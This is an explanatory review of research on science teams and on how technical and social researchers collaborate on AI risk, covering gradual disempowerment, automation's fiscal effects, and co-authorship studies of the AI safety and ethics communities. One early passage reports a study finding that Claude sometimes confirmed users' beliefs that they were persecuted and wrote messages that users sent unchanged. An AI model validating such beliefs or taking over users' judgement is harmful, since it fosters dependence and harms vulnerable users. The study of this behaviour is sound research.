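# What research on science teams says about joint work by technical and social researchers on AI risk

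## Why AI risk needs both technical and social research, and what team science is

Structural AI risk is the risk of harm from how artificial intelligence changes institutions, incentives and the balance of power. Such harm can occur without a faulty system or a malicious user. It depends both on what AI systems can do and on how economies, governments and cultures respond, so studying it requires both technical and social research. Technical researchers study the systems themselves and come mostly from computer science, machine learning and mathematics. Social researchers study individuals, institutions and values, and come from economics, political science, sociology, psychology, law, history and philosophy. Team science is the practice of scientists working together in groups, and the field that studies how they do this and what makes them succeed is called the science of team science.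 Its findings apply to AI risk research when one of these groups needs the other's results.

### People losing influence as AI replaces their work

One structural risk is that people lose influence over institutions that no longer need their work. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that states serve their citizens partly because they depend on them to pay taxes and to staff government offices and the army. Even if every AI system followed its instructions, a government funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to educate its people or let them vote on anything important. The closest existing case is the rentier state, which is funded largely by oil or similar income and so depends less on its citizens.

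A machine-learning researcher can study how much paid work AI systems can do. *Remote Labor Index* (2025) tested whether AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) could complete real freelance projects from start to finish. The best agent completed 2.5% of them. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The testers had also given the newer models better supporting software, which probably explains part of the rise.

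Technical researchers can also study what happens between a system and its users. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for signs that users were handing over their judgement. In some conversations, Claude confirmed a user's belief that they were being persecuted. In others, it wrote an entire personal message that the user then seemed to send word for word. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. They were more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and their share grew over time. Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for disempowerment. The team measured only this potential, since chat logs can't show how much say a person has lost over anything outside the chat.

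An economist starts from the public budget. Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, write a government's deficit before interest payments, as a share of the economy's value added, as

$$b = s_E - \tau_L s_L - \tau_K(1-s_L) - \tau_c(1-s_E) - \tilde{\tau}$$

Here $s_E$ is spending on public services and $s_L$ is the share of income that goes to labour. $\tau_L$, $\tau_K$ and $\tau_c$ are the tax rates on labour, capital and private consumption, and $\tilde{\tau}$ is other taxes, net of transfers and remaining spending. Most European countries tax labour more heavily than capital, so when automation moves one percentage point of income from wages to capital, the deficit widens by $\tau_L - \tau_K$ percentage points unless another change in the budget offsets this.

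In Bastani and colleagues' main scenario for the European Union, machines take over a further 5% of all tasks in the market sector and 2.5% in public services, and the economy grows by 12%. If public services expand as people demand more of them, the deficit still rises by nearly one percentage point of value added, but if the government freezes services in real terms, the deficit falls by 1.5 points. Bastani and colleagues do not predict which a government would choose. That question belongs to political science, as does the larger question of whether a government that raises less of its money from wages also listens less to wage earners.

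The economists chose the 5% and the 2.5% as scenarios. They take the pace of automation as given, leave out the cost and delay of adopting new technology, and state that they did not derive the size of their scenarios from existing measures of how exposed jobs are to AI. The Remote Labor Index can't supply the figures either, because it counts finished freelance projects, while the budget model needs the share of all tasks, including those in hospitals and schools, that employers will actually hand to machines. Getting from one number to the other requires knowing where AI systems still fail and also how a hospital decides what to automate, what the law lets it automate and what patients will accept, and few people have training in both areas.

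### Who the researchers are and where they work

Both kinds of researcher work in companies, universities, non-profits and government bodies, as the studies above illustrate. Four economists at Uppsala University in Sweden built the budget model, and one of them also works at a government institute that evaluates labour-market and education policy. The Center for AI Safety is an American non-profit. *Gradual Disempowerment* has six authors, who listed affiliations with three universities (Charles University in Prague, Montreal and Toronto), a British government research agency, the forecasting platform Metaculus and two small research organisations. They call the problem "highly interdisciplinary" and name economics, political science, sociology and anthropology among the fields it needs, but none of them listed a department in any of those fields.

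AI companies do social research too. In November 2026 OpenAI published *Work at the Frontier*, a labour economics study with the freelance marketplace Upwork on how AI is changing the demand for freelance work. An obvious reason to do this research at the companies is that they hold the job postings and chat logs, which outsiders mostly don't have. But OpenAI has a stake in the findings, since its product may be causing the change.

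### AI safety and AI ethics are a different division

Research on AI risk is also divided between two communities, AI safety and AI ethics. AI safety centres on failures and loss of control of capable systems, while AI ethics centres on fairness, accountability and harm from systems already in use. This divide partly matches the one between technical and social research, because much safety work consists of experiments on models and much ethics work draws on law, sociology and philosophy.

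But AI ethics and AI safety each include both technical and social research. A computer scientist who measures whether face-recognition software makes more errors on darker skin does technical work in AI ethics, as does a mathematician who proves that two definitions of fairness can't both hold. A philosopher who asks what it would mean for a machine to have its own goals, or a lawyer who drafts a treaty on dangerous models, does social research in AI safety. *Gradual Disempowerment* comes from the safety community and is mostly about economies, culture and states.

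The difference matters when bringing researchers together. A workshop for safety engineers and fairness engineers may resolve a long-running disagreement but include nobody who knows how a finance ministry works. An economist and a machine-learning researcher who both belong to the safety community can fill the gap in the budget model without talking to the ethics community. Counts of papers that safety and ethics authors write together therefore can't be used to measure how often technical and social researchers write together.

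### Three degrees of working together

Researchers usually use three terms to describe work that mixes disciplines. *The Science of Team Science* (Stokols, Hall and colleagues, 2008) explains all three with the same example, in which a pharmacologist, a health psychologist and a neuroscientist study the links between nicotine, brain chemistry, eating and exercise.

In multidisciplinary work, each of the three writes the section of a joint review that covers their own field's findings. They work separately or one after another, and combine the sections at the end. An AI equivalent would be a report on AI and employment in which a machine-learning researcher writes a chapter on capabilities and an economist writes one on wages. Either chapter could be published alone with little loss.

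In interdisciplinary work, the pharmacologist, the psychologist and the neuroscientist design and run one study together, using concepts and methods from all three fields, but each remains a specialist in their own. Measures of AI exposure are an example. Researchers take labour economists' lists of the tasks in each occupation and judge, task by task, what AI could do. Ranking occupations this way requires both the task lists and knowledge of AI. Bastani and colleagues cite four such studies and point out that they measure what is technically possible, not what firms actually use.

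In the transdisciplinary version, the three nicotine researchers use their results to build a new model of how tobacco, brain chemistry, insulin and obesity are connected, and the model extends the theories each of them brought. Such projects often also include people from outside research, such as community groups or companies, according to the National Academies' *The Science and Practice of Team Science* (2025). For AI, transdisciplinary work is so far mostly an ambition. Kulveit and colleagues propose "ecosystem alignment", the study of how to keep human values and human agency in a society of many people and AI systems. It might draw on systems ecology, institutional economics and complexity science, and they present it as fundamental research still to be done.

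The National Academies found that researchers and funders often use terms such as "interdisciplinary" and "transdisciplinary" interchangeably, which can affect who gets a grant and how reviewers judge proposals. A project's label is therefore poor evidence of how its researchers work together. A better guide is integration, the degree to which one field's concepts, methods or results change what the other field does in a joint project. Stokols and colleagues treat the integration a team achieves as an important test of success for interdisciplinary and transdisciplinary programmes, alongside the usual tests of originality, rigour and output.

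The budget model shows that technical and social research can be integrated to different degrees, even without a joint team. Bastani and colleagues cite an exposure study of Sweden to support their assumption that automation will be slower in public services than in the market sector. Knowledge about AI helped justify the direction of that assumption but did not determine the size of any scenario. The published figures would stay the same even if AI capabilities suddenly jumped.

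### Where the science of team science came from

The study of science teams began because funders wanted to know what they were getting for their money. By the early 2000s, American health agencies were paying for very large research programmes that crossed disciplines, on subjects including tobacco use, cancer communication and health disparities. Many involved between 50 and 200 investigators and ran for five years or more. Critics thought such programmes were a fad that drew good scientists away from work in their own disciplines.

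In October 2006 the National Cancer Institute, part of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), held a conference on the science of team science in Bethesda, Maryland, with another NIH office and the American Psychological Association. Hall, Vogel and colleagues (2018), in *The Science of Team Science*, trace the field's launch to that meeting. Stokols and colleagues wrote their overview to introduce the papers that came out of it, and said the field was still "amorphous" and had no agreed boundaries.

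Two reports then gave the field official standing. The National Research Council's *Enhancing the Effectiveness of Team Science* (2015) combined the new field's results with decades of psychology research on other teams, many of them outside science. By then, 90 percent of science and engineering publications had two or more authors. Ten years later, the W. M. Keck Foundation and 17 institutes and centres of the National Institutes of Health asked for a new review, and the resulting report from the National Academies called the field "not yet well developed".

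Much of the early thinking about integration came from tobacco and cancer centres, where a pharmacologist and a psychologist at least share the same patients. A machine-learning researcher and a political scientist may have nothing similar in common, so whether the lessons from medicine apply to them is partly a guess.

### A separate tradition: science and technology studies

Two of the best-known ideas about cooperation between unlike groups come from science and technology studies, an older field than team science that studies science as a social activity. Its researchers typically spend months or years inside one laboratory, museum or agency, or in its archives, and write up their findings as a case study. One of the ideas is the boundary object, a thing, document or category that several groups use in different ways but that keeps enough common structure for them to cooperate without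 agreeing. The other is the boundary organization, a lasting body that works between two social worlds, classically science and politics, and answers to both.

Team science research relies mostly on quantitative methods. Hall and colleagues started from 3,743 articles and kept 109 for their review. Of those, 62% used publication data, such as the number of papers a team produced or how often others cited them. Over 40% used surveys or similar methods, and little more than a tenth included interviews or observation. The reviewers excluded purely qualitative studies, including ethnographies, from the start. In 2015 the National Research Council likewise named science and technology studies and the anthropology of laboratories as relevant, but treated examining them in detail as outside its scope.

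Publication counts and case studies each miss something. If an economist and a machine-learning researcher publish what are really two papers under one title, the result still counts as a successful publication. A project of theirs that leads an AI company to change how it tests its models, but yields no article, adds nothing to the count. A case study would reveal both the disjointed paper and the change in testing, and could follow step by step how the change came about. However, it can't show how often such things happen, and the researcher may have picked the case because the cooperation had lasted.

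The big reviews of team science probably contain little about boundary objects because of the reviewers' rules for choosing studies. The reviewers never tested the idea in a way that could have shown it to be wrong.

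## How strong the evidence on science teams is

Quantitative studies of science teams mostly test whether groups that mix disciplines, universities or countries publish more papers and receive more citations. These groups usually do, but the studies rarely show that the mixing was the cause. More than 75% of the 109 studies in the review by Hall and colleagues relied on existing data, such as publication databases and administrative records. Lack of money is part of the reason, since such data are cheap or free and only 15% of the studies reported American grant support for research on science teams.

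### What mixed teams produce

Cross-disciplinary teams generally published more papers than comparison teams, published in a wider range of journals, and developed more innovative products. Medical papers appeared in high-impact journals more often when a basic scientist was among the authors than when clinicians wrote them alone. In one study, papers that cited fields as far apart as chemistry and social science had the highest citation counts.

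Two other studies that Hall and colleagues cite found that citations rose as the disciplines in a team or in its reference lists became more diverse, peaked at moderate diversity and then fell. To explain why both extremes might cause trouble, Hall and colleagues suggest that scientists whose expertise overlaps heavily compete for the same money and reputation, which makes trust harder to build. They add that scientists with almost no overlap may struggle to explain their ideas to each other, or may want different things from the project.

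These findings have conflicting implications for joint work on AI risk. Machine learning and political science are far apart, which is an advantage according to the study of distant citations but possibly too far according to the inverted-U finding. The studies also measured diversity in different ways, and a team leader can't tell from a peak on a citation index whether adding one political scientist to five engineers counts as moderate or extreme. Experience of working together may matter as much as the mix of fields. Teams with more departments tended to have less impact, but the difference was smaller when their members had collaborated before.

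### Universities, disciplines and coordination costs

Mixed teams also face coordination costs, the time and money spent dividing work, communicating and settling differences. Jonathon Cummings of Duke University and Sara Kiesler of Carnegie Mellon University studied how these costs affect research in three samples, each larger than the last.

Cummings and Kiesler (2003), in *Coordination and Success in Multidisciplinary Scientific Collaborations*, drew on 62 collaborations that one programme of the US National Science Foundation (NSF) supported in 1998 and 1999. Projects whose lead researchers came from more disciplines reported as many positive outcomes as the others, and did not appear to suffer more from poor coordination. Projects whose lead researchers came from more universities were significantly less well coordinated and reported fewer positive outcomes. Meeting in person reduced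 these problems somewhat.

With only 62 projects, the study could easily have missed a moderate harm from mixing disciplines. The NSF had also chosen these projects from a larger pool of applicants, so teams whose disciplines couldn't agree on a plan probably never entered the sample. If the result held generally, a machine-learning researcher would do better to work with a political scientist on the same campus than with another machine-learning researcher across the country.

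The second study, *Coordination costs and project outcomes in multi-university collaborations* (2007), covered 491 NSF-funded collaborations. Cummings and Kiesler found that coordination activities predicted outcomes such as new knowledge, new tools and trained students. Dividing responsibility for tasks and passing knowledge between investigators were especially important. Projects with more universities used fewer coordination activities and had fewer outcomes. The researchers then ran a mediation analysis, which tests whether a third factor accounts for the link between two others. They concluded that insufficient coordination explained why projects with more universities did worse.

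The projects that probably needed the most coordination coordinated the least. If coordination helps projects succeed, they could improve their chances by coordinating more, even if they can't move their members to one campus. But the causation could also run the other way, since investigators whose project is failing may stop meeting because they have nothing to discuss. In a later review of the field in *Science Policy Research Report*, Cummings (2018) classed both this study and the published version of the 62-project study as weak evidence about causes.

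Distance is one obvious reason for poor coordination. In a set of slides, Cummings (2010) listed its known effects, which include less informal conversation, less awareness of what colleagues are doing, and more delays and misunderstandings. He also listed differences between universities that might make coordination harder, such as which journals count as the best, when terms begin, how ethics boards work and who owns a patent. Some of these obstacles are mundane. Cummings and Kiesler interviewed a researcher whose project needed equipment from a partner university, but accounting rules and legal barriers prevented the team from moving it.

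For the third study, Cummings, Kiesler and colleagues (2013), in *Group Heterogeneity Increases the Risks of Large Group Size*, compared the publications and citations of 549 research groups before their projects started and five to nine years later. Larger groups were more productive, but each extra member added less when the group contained more disciplines or more institutions. A simple equation captures the pattern. If $n$ is the number of members and $h$ the number of disciplines, a group's output $P$ is

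$$P = a + bn + ch - d\,nh$$

One more member then adds $b - dh$. Suppose, with invented values, that $b$ is 2 papers and $d$ is 0.3. A new member adds 1.4 papers to a group with two disciplines, but only 0.5 to a group with five. The larger group still produces more in total, but a funder with a fixed budget gets much less from the hire into the five-discipline group.

The researchers' explanation is that people identify less with a group whose members differ a lot, and that this matters more in a large group, where motivating and coordinating everyone takes more work. They suggest using diversity in smaller, more cohesive units.

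### Why the results seem to conflict

More disciplines did no visible harm in the study of 62 projects, but in the later study of 549 groups, extra members added less to output when a group had more disciplines. Both results can be true. The first study used self-reported outcomes and examined the number of disciplines by itself. The later one counted publications and citations and examined the combined effect of disciplines and group size. Three disciplines may work well together in a group of four but not in a group of fifteen. The larger sample could also detect weaker effects.

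The results on universities are harder to reconcile. Hall and colleagues write that the evidence "overwhelmingly" indicates that teams spanning organisations and places are more productive and have more impact than less distributed teams or solo scientists. But Cummings and Kiesler found that projects involving more universities had fewer outcomes. I think the two findings most likely differ because of the choice of sample.

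Much of the evidence in the review comes from the author lists of published papers, which leave out every team that failed to publish. Cummings and Kiesler instead started from funded projects, including those that later produced little.

Cummings found a similar split in research on team size. Studies of dozens or hundreds of teams mostly looked at how well people worked together and found that larger teams did worse, while studies of thousands or millions of teams looked at output and found that larger teams did better. A large team may well coordinate badly and still publish more, because it has more people and a wider range of expertise. Results also depend on how output is measured. An analysis of 1.4 million papers, described in the University of Surrey's *Bigger and more diverse isn't always better* (2023), found that large teams often have more impact but struggle to get into top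 journals.

### Teams that share a grant but not the work

Counting the disciplines in a team doesn't show whether its members worked together. Cummings points out that members of some teams do the research together once they have a grant, while members of others divide the funding and work alone.

If researchers often divide the funding and work separately, some of the "mixed teams" in the research are barely teams. Comparing mixed and unmixed teams is then weak evidence about integration, because the average for mixed teams includes both those that combined their fields and those that only shared a budget. The benefits and drawbacks of integration could both be larger than the averages. An AI project with an economist and a machine-learning researcher on its grant application could be either kind of team. To find out which, a funder would have to ask how each researcher's results changed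 the other's work.

### What mixing fields costs a scientist

Working across fields also affects researchers' careers. *Interdisciplinary research may lead to increased visibility but also depresses scholarly productivity* (Leahey, 2017) summarises a study by Leahey, Christine Beckman and Taryn Stanko of about 32,000 articles by 854 scientists at American university research centres with industry partners.

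 They scored each article by the fields of the works it cited:

$$\text{score} = 1 - \sum_{i,j} s_{ij}\,p_i\,p_j$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of references that fall in field $i$, and $s_{ij}$ is the similarity of fields $i$ and $j$, which depends on how often other papers cite them together. The score increases with the distance between fields as well as their variety. For an article with half its references in each of two fields, the score is 0.1 if the fields are close, with a similarity of 0.8, and 0.45 if they are distant, with a similarity of 0.1.

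An increase of 0.1 in a scientist's average interdisciplinarity score was associated with about 7.7% fewer articles over a career and 6.9% more citations. The loss of output was small in absolute terms. A scientist at the 80th percentile of interdisciplinarity published 24 articles and received 297 citations, compared with 26 articles and 253 citations for one at the 20th percentile. But publishing less also makes a scientist less visible, and when the researchers included this indirect loss, the total effect on citations was slightly negative. Interdisciplinary work was also riskier, with more successes and more failures.

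Leahey calls the loss of output a "productivity penalty". The same scientists published less in the years when they did more interdisciplinary work, so the penalty is unlikely to arise just because less productive people choose such work. The problem seems to be distance between fields, since scientists who cited many fields published less only if those fields were dissimilar. Scientists who wrote separate papers in separate disciplines tended to publish more, which fits the idea that the hard part is combining distant fields in one piece of work.

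The researchers also checked whether journal review explained the penalty, but across 711 articles in two journals, more interdisciplinary papers did not spend longer in review. In a small survey covering 68 papers, scientists on more interdisciplinary projects reported less clear and more difficult communication, although the differences were only marginally significant. Groups that had published together before had a smaller penalty. Leahey concludes that most of the penalty arises early, while people plan, coordinate and carry out the research.

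In fields where interdisciplinary work was already common, scientists who did it faced little or no penalty. They may have had better training or more examples to follow. Joint work between machine learning and political science has few such examples, so the first researchers to do it will probably face a larger penalty than those who come later.

### What the National Academies recommend

The National Research Council's 2015 report listed features that make science teams difficult to run. Members have very different backgrounds and must combine deep expertise, people join and leave partway through, and groups within a large project may pursue conflicting goals. One of its nine recommendations was that funders require a collaboration plan with every team proposal. Applicants for interdisciplinary grants would also have to specify how they would integrate their perspectives and methods throughout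 the project.

Ten years later, the National Academies organised their advice by the stages of a project. At the start, leaders should work out what the task requires before choosing members, and the team should develop a shared language. Differences in language are a real problem in work on AI, where "agent" means any decision-maker in a model to an economist but usually means software that carries out tasks to a machine-learning engineer. While planning the research, members should agree on a team charter covering goals, roles and how to settle disputes. Once the work is under way, they should hold regular debriefs on what went well, what went badly and what to change in the next stage.

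The committee says only that these practices "offer the potential" to improve results if teams adapt them to their circumstances. Much of the evidence comes from organisational psychology and concerns teams outside science. The National Academies describe much of the support for best practices as "anecdotal or correlational". Evidence on training is especially thin. Hall and colleagues found only two articles with empirical results on training for team science. Today's programmes range from one-hour sessions to semester-long courses, and some have not been evaluated.

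Better studies are hard to do because a researcher has to recruit a whole team, find times when everyone is available and follow them for years. The National Academies add that scientists are often reluctant to take part, possibly because they are busy or doubt the validity of surveys and qualitative methods. Funders support science teams and research on teams in companies and the military, but they fund little research on science teams.

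A charter and a monthly debrief take a few hours, so a team can reasonably try them on weak evidence, but the same evidence would be a poor basis for reorganising a large research programme.

### Does mixing teams improve research?

Mixed teams may be cited more because of which teams end up in the data. If so, a funder would be mistaken to add a social researcher to every technical team it supports on the basis of that citation advantage.

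Cummings describes how teams can drop out before publishing together. Some form but never apply for a grant, and some apply and are turned down. Others win the money but split it and work separately, or write a paper that no journal accepts. A publication database includes only the teams that got through all these steps, and at each step the teams that remained probably had a better fit between their members or worked together better.

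Comparing only published papers can mislead. Suppose 100 mixed teams and 100 single-discipline teams start work, and each successful team publishes one paper. Thirty mixed teams succeed, with an average of 20 citations, and 60 single-discipline teams succeed, with an average of 15. The mixed teams look better in a database of published papers, but they average only 6 citations per team that started, compared with 9 for the single-discipline teams.

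A team's membership can itself be uncertain. Cummings describes a hypothetical five-member team that loses two people before applying for funding, gains two as a condition of receiving it, loses two more during the research and gains two while writing up the results. The team's paper lists five authors, but nine people took part. If successful projects attract members and failing ones lose them, large teams will look more productive even if size has no effect on productivity.

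Scientists also choose their partners. Hall and colleagues point out that many researchers act as free agents, who can avoid colleagues after a failed project or decline a collaboration that doesn't suit their goals. Leahey, Beckman and Stanko compared the same scientists in different years, which removes fixed differences in talent but not differences between projects. A scientist may work with a distant field only when the idea is unusually good, and some of the apparent benefit of mixing fields would then come from the idea itself.

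Cit counts are a limited measure because they don't show whether a result is correct or whether anyone outside research can use it. A wrong forecast of job losses from AI could receive hundreds of citations, many from economists explaining the error. A paper that draws on two fields may also be cited more because it has two audiences. Audience size is probably not the whole explanation, though, because the citation advantage remained when Leahey and her co-authors controlled for the size of the field and the number of subject categories a paper belonged to.

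Experiments would help most, but there are hardly any. Cummings found no published study, randomised or otherwise, that gave strong evidence about how the size of a science team affects its work. He proposed that funders randomly assign grant proposals to review panels, only some of which would assess team size and plans for integration. The funder could then compare how the teams performed. This would test only a review procedure, not whether mixed teams do better research, but an agency could feasibly do it.

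The evidence for the drawbacks of mixing disciplines is somewhat stronger than the evidence for the benefits. Samples of published work leave out the worst failures, so they should make collaboration look easier than it is. Leahey and her co-authors still found a productivity penalty in such a sample, and Cummings and Kiesler, using a different method, found coordination problems in funded projects. The benefits appear mainly in citation data, which would overstate them because the failures are missing.

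### What may not carry over to AI companies

Much technical work on AI takes place in companies, but Hall and colleagues excluded industry teams from their review. They also note that the generally positive results for large, complex science teams seem to conflict with research on other teams, including those in industry. Part of the reason may be that professors can leave a bad collaboration, while employees usually work with whoever the company assigns. A company that places a sociologist on an engineering team is therefore doing something quite different from what most of these studies observed.

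Some university obstacles matter less inside a company. Employees don't need tenure committees to recognise joint papers, and a manager can put two people in the same room. Some evidence suggests that working in person helps. The National Academies describe research by Gibbs, Mengel and Siemroth on more than 48,000 information technology professionals at a firm in India. When staff moved from the office to working from home, they submitted as many ideas as before, but the average quality fell. Under hybrid work, they submitted fewer ideas. These were mostly engineers, however, so the study provides little evidence about engineers working with social researchers.

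AI also changes faster than these studies can track. Cummings, Kiesler and colleagues measured output five to nine years after projects began. The best score on the Remote Labor Index, the test of AI agents on freelance projects, rose about sixfold between 2025 and July 2026. An economist and an engineer who spend their first year learning each other's vocabulary may find the systems they planned to study obsolete. Mixed teams tend to publish less at first. A five-year cancer programme has time for that delay, but the same delay could make a study of current AI systems useless. Questions about how governments respond to automation will probably stay relevant for longer.

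Secrecy may be the largest difference. Passing knowledge between investigators was one of the activities that best predicted success in the 491 NSF projects, but a company has commercial and security reasons to restrict it. A political scientist at a university may not be able to see test results that would change the research question, and an engineer at the company may not be able to explain why the question is wrong. Regular meetings would help them little unless the company also agreed on what the engineer could share.

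## How much the two sides work together on AI risk now

Technical and social researchers seldom write papers about AI together, and their joint teams seem to produce a smaller share of research on AI's social effects than they did ten years ago. The evidence is thin, because most people who have measured collaboration on AI risk looked at the split between AI safety and AI ethics. Both communities contain both kinds of researcher, so these figures don't directly measure how often technical and social researchers work together.

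### Co-authorship between safety and ethics

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 102,329 papers from twelve conference series between 2020 and 2025, most of them on machine learning or language processing. They kept papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to discard those whose main topic was neither safety nor ethics. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

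A paper counted as pure safety if all its keyword matches came from the safety list, and as pure ethics if they all came from the ethics list. The remaining 9.5% of papers counted as mixed. Authors got labels in the same way, based on all their papers together.

Of the co-authorship ties, 83.1% joined two authors from the same community. This share is a measure of homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. Of the ties that involved a safety author, 73.5% joined two safety authors. The equivalent figure for ethics was 68.2%.

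A high share of ties between authors of the same kind can arise by chance. If 90% of the authors in a network worked on safety and everyone picked co-authors at random, 82% of ties would still join two authors of the same kind. Roytburg and Miller compared the real network with two null models, artificial versions of the network that show what chance alone would produce. In one, they left every tie in place and assigned the safety and ethics labels at random. In the other, they kept each author's number of ties but randomized their co-authors. They ran each model 1,000 times, and homophily was significantly higher in the real network than in either model.

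The published shares also allow a rough estimate of what chance would give. Let $x$ be the number of ties between a safety author and an ethics author, $S$ the number between two safety authors and $E$ the number between two ethics authors. Then

$$\frac{S}{S+x} = 0.735 \;\Rightarrow\; S \approx 2.77x, \qquad \frac{E}{E+x} = 0.682 \;\Rightarrow\; E \approx 2.14x$$

$$\frac{S+E}{S+E+x} \approx \frac{4.92}{5.92} \approx 0.831$$

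This reproduces the overall figure, so the calculation almost certainly used only two groups, and the ties of mixed authors were either left out or assigned to one side. The network contained 1,233 pure safety authors and 1,003 pure ethics authors. If they had chosen each other at random, about 51% of ties would have stayed within a community. The actual figure of 83% is higher, so the separation is real, but it is smaller than 83% alone suggests.

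The mixed authors are stronger evidence against the idea of two closed camps. The network covers only the 4,564 people with at least two papers in the collection, and 51% of them counted as mixed. Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1% as collaborations between authors who work exclusively on one side, which is hard to reconcile with half the authors in the network being mixed.

Some of this mixing may be an artefact of the keywords. Roytburg and Miller tested the keyword lists on 225 papers they had labelled by hand and found false-positive rates of 41% for safety and 56% for ethics. The language model then removed irrelevant papers, but the safety and ethics labels still came from keywords. "Validation" is on the safety list and "transparency" is on the ethics list, so a fairness paper that mentions validating a dataset could count as mixed. Errors like this would make the two communities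 look more connected than they are.

### The people who connect the groups

Roytburg and Miller also looked for brokers, people who connect groups that would otherwise be unconnected. They traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety authors and ethics authors, and 58.0% of these chains passed through the 1% of authors with the most co-authors. They conclude that exchange between the communities depends on a handful of people and would collapse without them.

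The study's null models weaken much of this finding. With the labels shuffled, the top 1% still carried 52.9% of the paths, so only about five of the 58 percentage points have anything to do with safety and ethics. For the top 5% of authors, the difference is smaller (88.1% against 86.4%). In any network where a few people have a great many co-authors, short chains tend to run through them, whatever the people at either end work on. Removing the 100 best-connected authors cut the top 1%'s share to zero, but it did the same in the shuffled network. The top 1%'s share was lower in the rewired network, at 38.3%, so the way authors cluster also matters, though clusters can form around a university or a technique as easily as around a community.

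The distances between authors are also mixed evidence. Chains of five or fewer co-author links connected 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% in the shuffled network. But they connected only 15.0% of pairs of ethics authors. On average, ethics researchers were, if anything, slightly closer to safety researchers than to each other. Part of the gap between the communities may come from ethics researchers working in small, scattered groups.

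A smaller study, *What holds AI safety together?*, looked for brokers within AI safety. Anna Thieser and a fellow doctoral student in social science mapped the co-authors of 200 safety papers from 2015 to 2025. The papers had 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. The students chose the papers by hand to represent what people in the field regard as its canon. They started from landmark papers and checked their choices against four expert reading lists. They posted the map online and asked readers for corrections.

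More than 95% of the authors belonged to one connected network. The students ranked them by betweenness, which measures how often a person lies on the shortest path between two others. Fewer than 10% of all authors listed more than one affiliation across their papers, but they made up more than 60% of the top quarter by betweenness. Most of them had changed jobs mid-career, often between a university and a company.

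These percentages can both be true only if fewer than one author in six is above the 75th percentile, rather than the expected one in four. This is probably because most authors appear on a single paper. Such authors normally don't link other authors to each other, so they all tie at zero. An author also generally needs at least two papers to show a change of affiliation. People with several papers would therefore dominate both the group above the 75th percentile and the group that changed affiliation, even if changing jobs did nothing to connect the field. A fairer test would compare authors who changed affiliation with equally productive authors who stayed at one institution.

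Readers objected mainly to the sample. One thought 200 papers was too few and pointed out that MATS, a fellowship programme for AI safety researchers, had alone contributed to about 185 papers. Fellowships take mentors from universities and companies, and fellows may list their graduate school as their affiliation, so universities could look more central than they are. Another reader noted that a canon drawn from particular reading lists affects the result, since one well-known paper in the sample had about 5,000 citing papers. Thieser replied that "every purposive sample is opinionated" and that the students planned to eventually try a larger, less selective collection.

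The map shows how much sectors mix, not disciplines. On a scale where 1 means that institutions work only with their own type and 0 means that type makes no difference, the network scored 0.087, so universities, companies and non-profits mix almost freely in this sample. That is encouraging for access to data and computing power, but collaborators from different sectors may still all be machine-learning researchers.

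### How often papers discuss the other community

Co-authorship data don't show when researchers read and respond to each other's work without writing together. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) looked for such exchanges in the papers themselves. They gathered 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers from an earlier collection and the websites of 35 laboratories and researchers. They left 19 of the 3,555 papers out of the scoring because the full text was not online.

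They had a language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, score each paper from 1 to 4 on two scales. Engagement measures how directly a paper discusses the other community's positions. A passing citation earns a 2, and a real discussion earns at least a 3. Integration measures how far a paper brings the two communities' concepts, methods or problems into one framework. Treating scores below 3 as low gives four modes of engagement:

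| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 |

An ethics paper that dismisses talk of human extinction as a distraction from present harm is an example of radical confrontation. A paper classed as compartmentalised coexistence covers both sides' concerns but doesn't address their disagreements. A critical bridging paper discusses the disagreements and also develops something joint, such as a problem definition or a governance proposal. Disengagement accounts for 95.4% of the papers and critical bridging for 1.7%.

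To check the model, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves. These were all 172 that the model had first placed in one of the three rare modes, plus 100 from disengagement. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two raters agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If chance gave 50% agreement and the raters agreed on 74% of papers, kappa would be 0.48. That was the actual kappa for engagement, and integration scored 0.38. These are mediocre results.

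Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh then read the model's explanation wherever the scores differed, and changed their own score if the explanation convinced them. Kappa rose to 0.68 and 0.62, which they call substantial agreement. But the higher figures partly reflect how often the explanations changed their minds, so the earlier pair is a better guide to how reliable the scores are.

The count of 59 bridging papers is uncertain. If even 1% of the papers the model labelled disengaged belonged in the rare modes, it would have missed about 34 of those papers, and a random check of 100 papers would have had a better than one-in-three chance of including none of them. The finding that most papers are disengaged is much more reliable. Even if the rare modes had three times as many papers as the model found, 86% of all papers would still be disengaged.

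The meaning of disengagement is less clear. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define it as a deliberate refusal to engage, but they count a paper on how image classifiers handle noisy data as disengaged just because it never mentions fairness. In their collection, 75% of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers never refer to the other field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh don't compare these rates with those of other neighbouring fields, and most papers in labour economics probably don't discuss health economics either.

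Safety papers were more likely than ethics papers to be classed as critical bridging (2.1% against 1.2%) and less likely to be classed as radical confrontation (0.3% against 1.5%). The 59 bridging papers focused heavily on values and governance. None dealt with making systems robust against attack, which was a subject of a fifth of the disengaged papers. The engineering side of safety research was therefore largely absent from the papers that connected the two communities.

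The newest measurement suggests that this engineering side is growing quickly. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences by title and abstract. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 (roughly 35) to 6.4% in 2025 (nearly 1,300), overtaking ethics papers. Of the safety papers, 94% relied on automated metrics. Only 11% mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers.

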